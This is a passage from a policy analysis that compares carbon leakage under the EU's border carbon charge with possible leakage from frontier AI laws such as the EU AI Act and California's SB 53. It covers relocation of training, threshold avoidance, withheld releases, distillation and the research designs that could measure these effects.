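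There is therefore no measured effect on leakage yet, but the reporting phase did produce better data. In the last quarter of 2023, only 8% of reported imports came with real emissions figures instead of default ones. By the second quarter of 2025, the share was 53%, and for consignments above 1,000 tonnes it had been at least 90% since summer 2024. The EU has since exempted importers of up to 50 tonnes a year, which removes about 90% of importers but only 1% of the emissions.

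Trade has changed little, as far as the data show. The Centre for European Reform's *Learning from CBAM's transitional phase* found no visible effect on imports a year after reporting began. Importers did not yet owe anything, so this shows only that the paperwork did not stop the trade. In the first six days of 2026, after the charge took effect, importers declared about 1.66 million tonnes of goods, compared with an average of about 1.5 million per six days in the reporting phase, according to Balkan Green Energy News. The charge did not immediately stop imports, but 98% of these early shipments were iron and steel, so the figures are weak evidence about the other goods.

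The charge is unlikely to have a large effect on total trade. Dolphin (2026), a European Central Bank working paper, estimates that it adds only 0.1% to the value of EU imports, although the effect could be sizeable for iron, steel and aluminium. Any leakage study will need to look at individual products, where a change is large enough to detect.

The charge may already be affecting Indian steel exports. The European Commission cites a study that compared exporters with different emissions per tonne. Companies with emissions close to or below the EU average kept their sales stable and raised prices by 2 to 3%, while high-emission companies' prices fell by about 9%. This suggests that European buyers were preparing for the charge, but reshuffling would produce the same pattern if India's cleaner steel went to Europe and the rest went elsewhere. To tell the difference, researchers would need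 to know whether the cleaner companies had expanded or the others had cleaned up their plants.

The border charge also does nothing about leakage caused by cheaper fuel, and it does not help European companies compete in countries without a carbon price. The European Commission estimated that producers of the covered goods would lose about 15 million free allowances in 2026 and 2027, worth €1.4 billion. Companies that sell in Europe get some protection in return, because their foreign competitors have to pay too, but exporters get none for the goods they sell abroad. Haas (2026) reports in *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances* that the economists Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl conclude the charge could protect heavy industry less than free allowances did, especially steelmakers that export.

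Leakage could also move further down the supply chain. If imported steel carries a charge but an imported machine made of the same steel does not, a manufacturer has a reason to make the machine outside the EU. On 1 December, the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced a provisional deal on stronger rules. Silva's *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (2026) reports that, under the deal, the charge will apply from January 2028 to 417 more products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

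The European Commission must assess the charge's effect on leakage, including through exports, by 2028 and every two years after that. The first assessment will have at most two years of data, from a period when companies still received most of their free allowances. That may be enough to detect changes in trade, but probably not enough to tell where companies will build their next plants.

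## Whether AI oversight causes leakage

The leakage rate can be applied to AI with little change. It is the increase in frontier training or deployment that a rule causes outside its coverage, divided by the decrease it causes within. Nobody appears to have estimated this rate for a frontier AI law yet. The laws are recent, and most of the available evidence concerns other kinds of rules, such as data protection and export controls.

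The main difference from carbon is that the EU's AI Act applies to models on the EU market, even if they were trained abroad, whereas the EU's carbon price doesn't apply to a steelmaker's foreign plants.

| What the company does | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad but sells in the same places | Still applies | Still applies |
| Keeps a model off the EU market | Does not apply to that model | Still applies |
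| Uses a model only inside the company | Mostly does not apply | Applies above 10^26 FLOP |
| Trains with less compute | Strictest duties usually end at 10^25 FLOP | Duties for frontier models end at 10^26 FLOP |

A model can leave the scope of one law and remain under another. If a company keeps a large model off the European market, an analyst who looks only at the EU will count a loss of oversight, even though California still requires the company to provide a framework and incident reports.

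### Four changes that look alike

Companies may respond to a law by moving work abroad (relocation) or by changing the work so that it falls below the legal definition (threshold avoidance). Both lower the coverage share. But the share also falls if foreign developers grow for reasons unrelated to the law, or if better algorithms take models below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid it.

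The table shows an invented country that introduces a compute threshold. The figures are the units of compute developers use for models near the frontier. The middle column is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe.

| | Year before the rule | Two years later, without the rule | Two years later, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, above the threshold | 100 | 150 | 130 |
| At home, below the threshold | 10 | 25 | 33 |
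| Abroad | 50 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 160 | 255 | 251 |

The rule reduces development above the threshold by 20 units. Eight of them move abroad, so the leakage rate through relocation is 40%. Another eight stay in the country but fall below the threshold, and four disappear. Development outside the rule grows by 61 units between the first and last columns, but the rule causes only 16 of them. Someone who saw only those two columns might blame the rule for all 61.

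The share of compute above the threshold at home falls from 63% to 52%, but it would have fallen to 59% even without relocation. The distinction matters because lowering the threshold, for example, would help with technical progress but would do nothing about relocation.

Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP look much more like technical progress than avoidance, since the company had itself been recommending a lower threshold.

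### Moving training abroad

Concern about relocation predates the laws. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that private AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national regulation might lead to competition between regulators instead of more responsible development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed "regulatory flight" among its open questions.

OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for deregulation. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and its warning is a prediction rather than evidence that projects have moved. OpenAI also told the British government that companies make strategic decisions about where to train, but that was in a consultation on copyright. Copyright law gives companies a stronger reason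 to move than the frontier laws do, because it can depend on where the copying takes place.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also calls the idea that Chinese AI development is a "wild west" largely a myth. If so, a company that left Europe or California for China would still be regulated, though China's rules are mainly about content.

The costs also make companies unlikely to relocate in response to today's frontier laws. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $30 billion. Even a hundred violations of SB 53 at the maximum penalty would cost $100 million, or about 0.3% of the price of the data centre. A law that made companies wait for permission to train could change this. Spread over five years, $30 billion is $500 million a month, so companies might relocate to avoid a delay that left their chips idle for several months. None of the frontier laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois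 requires such permission.

#### Chinese developers and US export controls

The closest thing to an observed case of relocation comes from US chip restrictions. Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. Because foreign companies own the data centres, the Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips without importing them. According to Techzine, which cites the same report, this training abroad has increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States further restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

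The timing suggests that the restriction caused at least part of the shift, but nobody can reliably measure it. Epoch AI leaves rented offshore compute out of its totals for China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be remotely accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents (H100e), but its main conclusion is that the true figure is unknown.

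Another way to estimate how much compute Chinese companies use abroad is to start with ChinaTalk's estimate of their total, 2.8 million H100e, which includes rented compute. Subtracting the roughly 2 million H100e in China would leave about 0.8 million abroad. But ChinaTalk's 90% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the amount abroad could be anywhere from zero to 2.8 million. Calculating a leakage rate would also require knowing how much the Chinese companies would have rented abroad without the restrictions.

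The United States responded on 19 November 2026 with a rule that BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, presented as a way to stop companies getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

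"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit applies to linked data centres combined as well as to single sites, so it leaves little room for frontier training.

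Early reports suggest that the rule matters to Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could also push the release of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, some of the response to scarce chips is better engineering, which a count of relocated chips would miss.

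This case shows that large-scale training can move between countries within months when companies rent their chips. It is much weaker evidence that safety rules would cause such moves. The restrictions denied Chinese companies chips they needed, so they could not comply and keep training at home as before. A frontier developer in California can comply with safety rules and carry on there by writing a framework and filing reports. The Chinese companies also did not escape any AI safety law by moving, and China's rules still applied to the services they offered to the public in China.

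Legislators can learn from the November rule to attach duties to something that is hard to move. A company can switch data centres far more easily than it can change its parent. BIS (2026) had already reminded exporters in May that some licence requirements depend on where a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is located.

Leakage may also occur through chip rental prices, much as carbon leakage occurs through fuel prices. If a rule leads some developers to rent fewer chips, others can rent them more cheaply. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A one-month fall could have many causes. But if a safety law cut covered training substantially, uncovered developers could gain from lower prices even if no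 developer relocated.

### Withholding products from Europe

Evidence on withheld products is much better than evidence on relocated training, because outsiders can see release dates. GovAI compared when 375 language models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became available in different markets between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

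Delays to the best models were rare. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any other regulation apart from data protection law, delayed releases. Delays became less common over time, and the four companies delayed no public release in the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied. Figueiredo's (2026) *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* fairly summarizes the period GovAI studied. But the data end before the Commission could enforce those duties, so they are weak evidence of how companies will behave now that the AI Office can fine them.

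Companies' stated reasons are less reliable. Markeviciute (2026) notes that they commonly cite the AI Act, along with data protection and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it held back new Siri features from European iPhones. A measure that counted every delayed AI product as a response to AI oversight would include cases like this one. Companies also have a reason to blame regulators. In *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*, civil society groups told Kroet (2025) that European consumers were not missing out.

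Not every delay in Europe comes from European law. In June, a US directive blocked foreign access to some of Anthropic's models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) appeared in September. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

Small developers could respond differently from the large companies in GovAI's data. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched public pages on Hugging Face for references to the Act. Of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications, 1,394 mentioned it, and most of those contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. Nine contained claims that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of these claims was that the model's training compute was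 too low, citing a figure of 10^23 FLOP that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found an announcement that the developer of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, had deprecated versions 2.0 and 2.1 to simplify its range and prepare for the Act's requirements. This is direct evidence that the law influenced a decision, but the models were old and far from the frontier. The search had no comparison group and would miss a developer that left Europe without announcing it.

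Even if the AI Act did cause a company to withhold a model from Europe, leakage would occur only if European users switched to something the Act does not cover. Withholding the model from Europeans would not make Americans use it more. Suppose the model would have had 100 units of use in Europe. Users move 60 units to other covered models and 10 to uncovered ones, and give up the other 30. Use of covered models falls by 40 units and use of uncovered models rises by 10, so the leakage rate is 10/40, or 25%. Release dates alone are not enough to calculate this rate, because they do not show what users did instead.

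### Capability that passes to other developers

Other developers can acquire a covered company's capabilities even if no training run or data centre moves. They can download published weights, learn from published research or use distillation. The Center for Data Innovation lists other techniques for producing smaller models from larger ones, including quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them.

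The best-known dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems even though Moonshot had comparatively little compute.

If the allegations are true, distillation transferred capability from developers covered by California's SB 53 to one that may not be. This is leakage only if the law caused it, and nothing suggests that it did. Distillation saves money, so developers would have the same reason to use it if SB 53 did not exist. A safety law would cause this kind of leakage if, for example, it delayed a covered company's release and customers paid an uncovered rival to build a substitute.

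Oversight could also slow AI development outside its reach. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation have become more effective and helped delay GLM-5.5. The companies have commercial reasons for these safeguards, but a law requiring strong protection of models would tend to have the same effect. The leakage rate would then be negative, as it is when a carbon price lowers emissions abroad.

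The leakage rate depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a rule leads a covered company to cancel a training run of 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and an uncovered company reaches the same capability with 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP by learning from existing models. The leakage rate is 7% by training compute but 100% by number of models at that capability level. The second figure is more relevant to a law about dangerous capabilities.

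### Keeping models internal

A company can also keep its model in-house. The EU's AI Act gives companies more reason to do this than California's law does, because the Act mostly exempts internal use. That exemption may be narrower than companies assume. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that companies never release. Whether it does matters in practice, because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report.

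There is no good evidence that regulation is why Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their strongest models internal. Employees' accounts point to safety fears instead. A company might also hold a model back for lack of chips to serve it, or because the model is more valuable for the company's own research.

If a risk assessment required by the AI Act persuades a company not to release a model, the Act has worked as intended. If the company then uses the model internally, that use may fall outside the Act. This case meets the definition of leakage, but treating it as as serious a failure as a secret training run abroad would be misleading.

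### When standards spread

Rules can also extend oversight beyond the jurisdiction that adopts them. Under the *Brussels effect*, international companies follow EU rules everywhere because they want access to the European market and find one standard easier than several. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) cites researchers who expect the AI Act to have this effect.

European oversight of frontier models could plausibly benefit users elsewhere. A company trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so a risk assessment for Europe covers much of what users elsewhere receive. Safeguards built into the model during training are also expensive to remove for other markets. Filters and product features are easier to vary by country, and the companies in GovAI's data clearly do sometimes treat Europe differently. They released 89% of their models there without delay, but that doesn't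 prove they applied the same safety standards everywhere. A better test would be whether a company that changed its evaluations for the AI Act also applied the changes to models it did not sell in Europe.

The evidence is stronger for laws. California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York's law originally applied only to models whose training compute had cost at least $100 million, and that the March 2026 amendments replaced this condition with California's wording.

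Copying another government's frontier AI law does not always raise coverage. New York's and Illinois's laws cover few models that California's does not. Worldwide coverage would rise far more if the next government to copy the law had developers that no frontier law yet covered.

Governments could reduce leakage by making access to chips conditional on oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring countries without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing the most advanced chips. A developer would gain little by moving to a country without rules, because it could not get enough chips there. The proposal relies on a supply chain in which one to three companies control many of the steps. It also assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge amounts of compute, and its author accepts that large gains in efficiency would weaken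 the case.

### How researchers could measure AI leakage

Most of the data for a good leakage study are inside companies, but some designs are possible now.

| Design | Data needed | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activity before and after a law | Training compute by company and place, for several years | Apparently not for frontier laws |
| Look for clustering just below a threshold | Exact training compute on both sides of the threshold | Apparently not |
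| Compare release dates by region | Release dates, and the reasons for delays | GovAI, up to May 2026 |
| Measure how long companies keep finished models internal | Dates when training ended and release began | Apparently not |

#### Before-and-after comparisons

A before-and-after comparison would naturally use 1 January 2026 for California and 2 August 2026 for enforcement in the EU, but companies can respond before those dates. The developer of Stable Diffusion deprecated its old models in anticipation of the Act's 2026 requirements, so a comparison that began in August would miss that decision. Other events, such as the new American export rule, fall within the same few months.

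Investment data are public, but they are a poor substitute for data on compute. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. It also finds that computing infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, mostly because of a single combination of investor and country. The share falls to 28% when the data include only EU member states. A single large deal could therefore be mistaken for AI development moving elsewhere because of regulation.

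#### Clustering below a threshold

Economists often detect responses to tax thresholds by looking for an unusual number of people just below them. The same method could help distinguish threshold avoidance from technical progress in AI. More efficient training should reduce the compute used for models of all sizes, while avoidance should produce a cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Researchers could compare the result with data from years before the law, or with the pattern around compute levels where no duty begins.

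The small number of models is a serious problem. The approximation from Kumar and Manning's data gives about 15 new models a year for each factor of ten in compute, so only one or two should fall between 80% and 100% of any threshold. Four in one year would be suspicious but would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. Public estimates of compute can also be wrong by a factor of four, which is far too imprecise for a window this narrow. Companies have to notify the Commission only about models that reach 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator would also need confidential figures for models below that threshold.

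#### Release dates by region

GovAI's study is the easiest to extend. The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Before enforcement, the share of delayed releases was four percentage points higher in the EU than in the UK. If the share later became 15% in the EU and 8% in the UK, the gap would have grown to seven points, and the extra three could reasonably count as an effect of the Act, provided nothing else had changed differently in the two places.

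Researchers could also compare models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to those trained with less. The Act's strictest duties mostly apply above that level, while data protection law applies to models of any size. If the Act causes delays, they should increase most among the largest models.

Either comparison will take time. A researcher would need about 175 releases before the change and 175 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the EU's delay rate from 11% to 22%, at the usual 5% significance level. GovAI's 375 releases over eight years average 47 a year, so collecting the second group would take nearly four years at that rate. Adding Chinese and smaller developers would shorten the wait.

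#### Time spent inside the company

For internal models, the best measure would be the time between the end of training and release. If the EU's law encourages companies to keep models internal, this interval should grow after August 2026, especially for models without an obvious safety problem. Only the companies know when training ended. California could ask for these dates in the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers already send it, and publish the average interval without revealing anything about a particular model.
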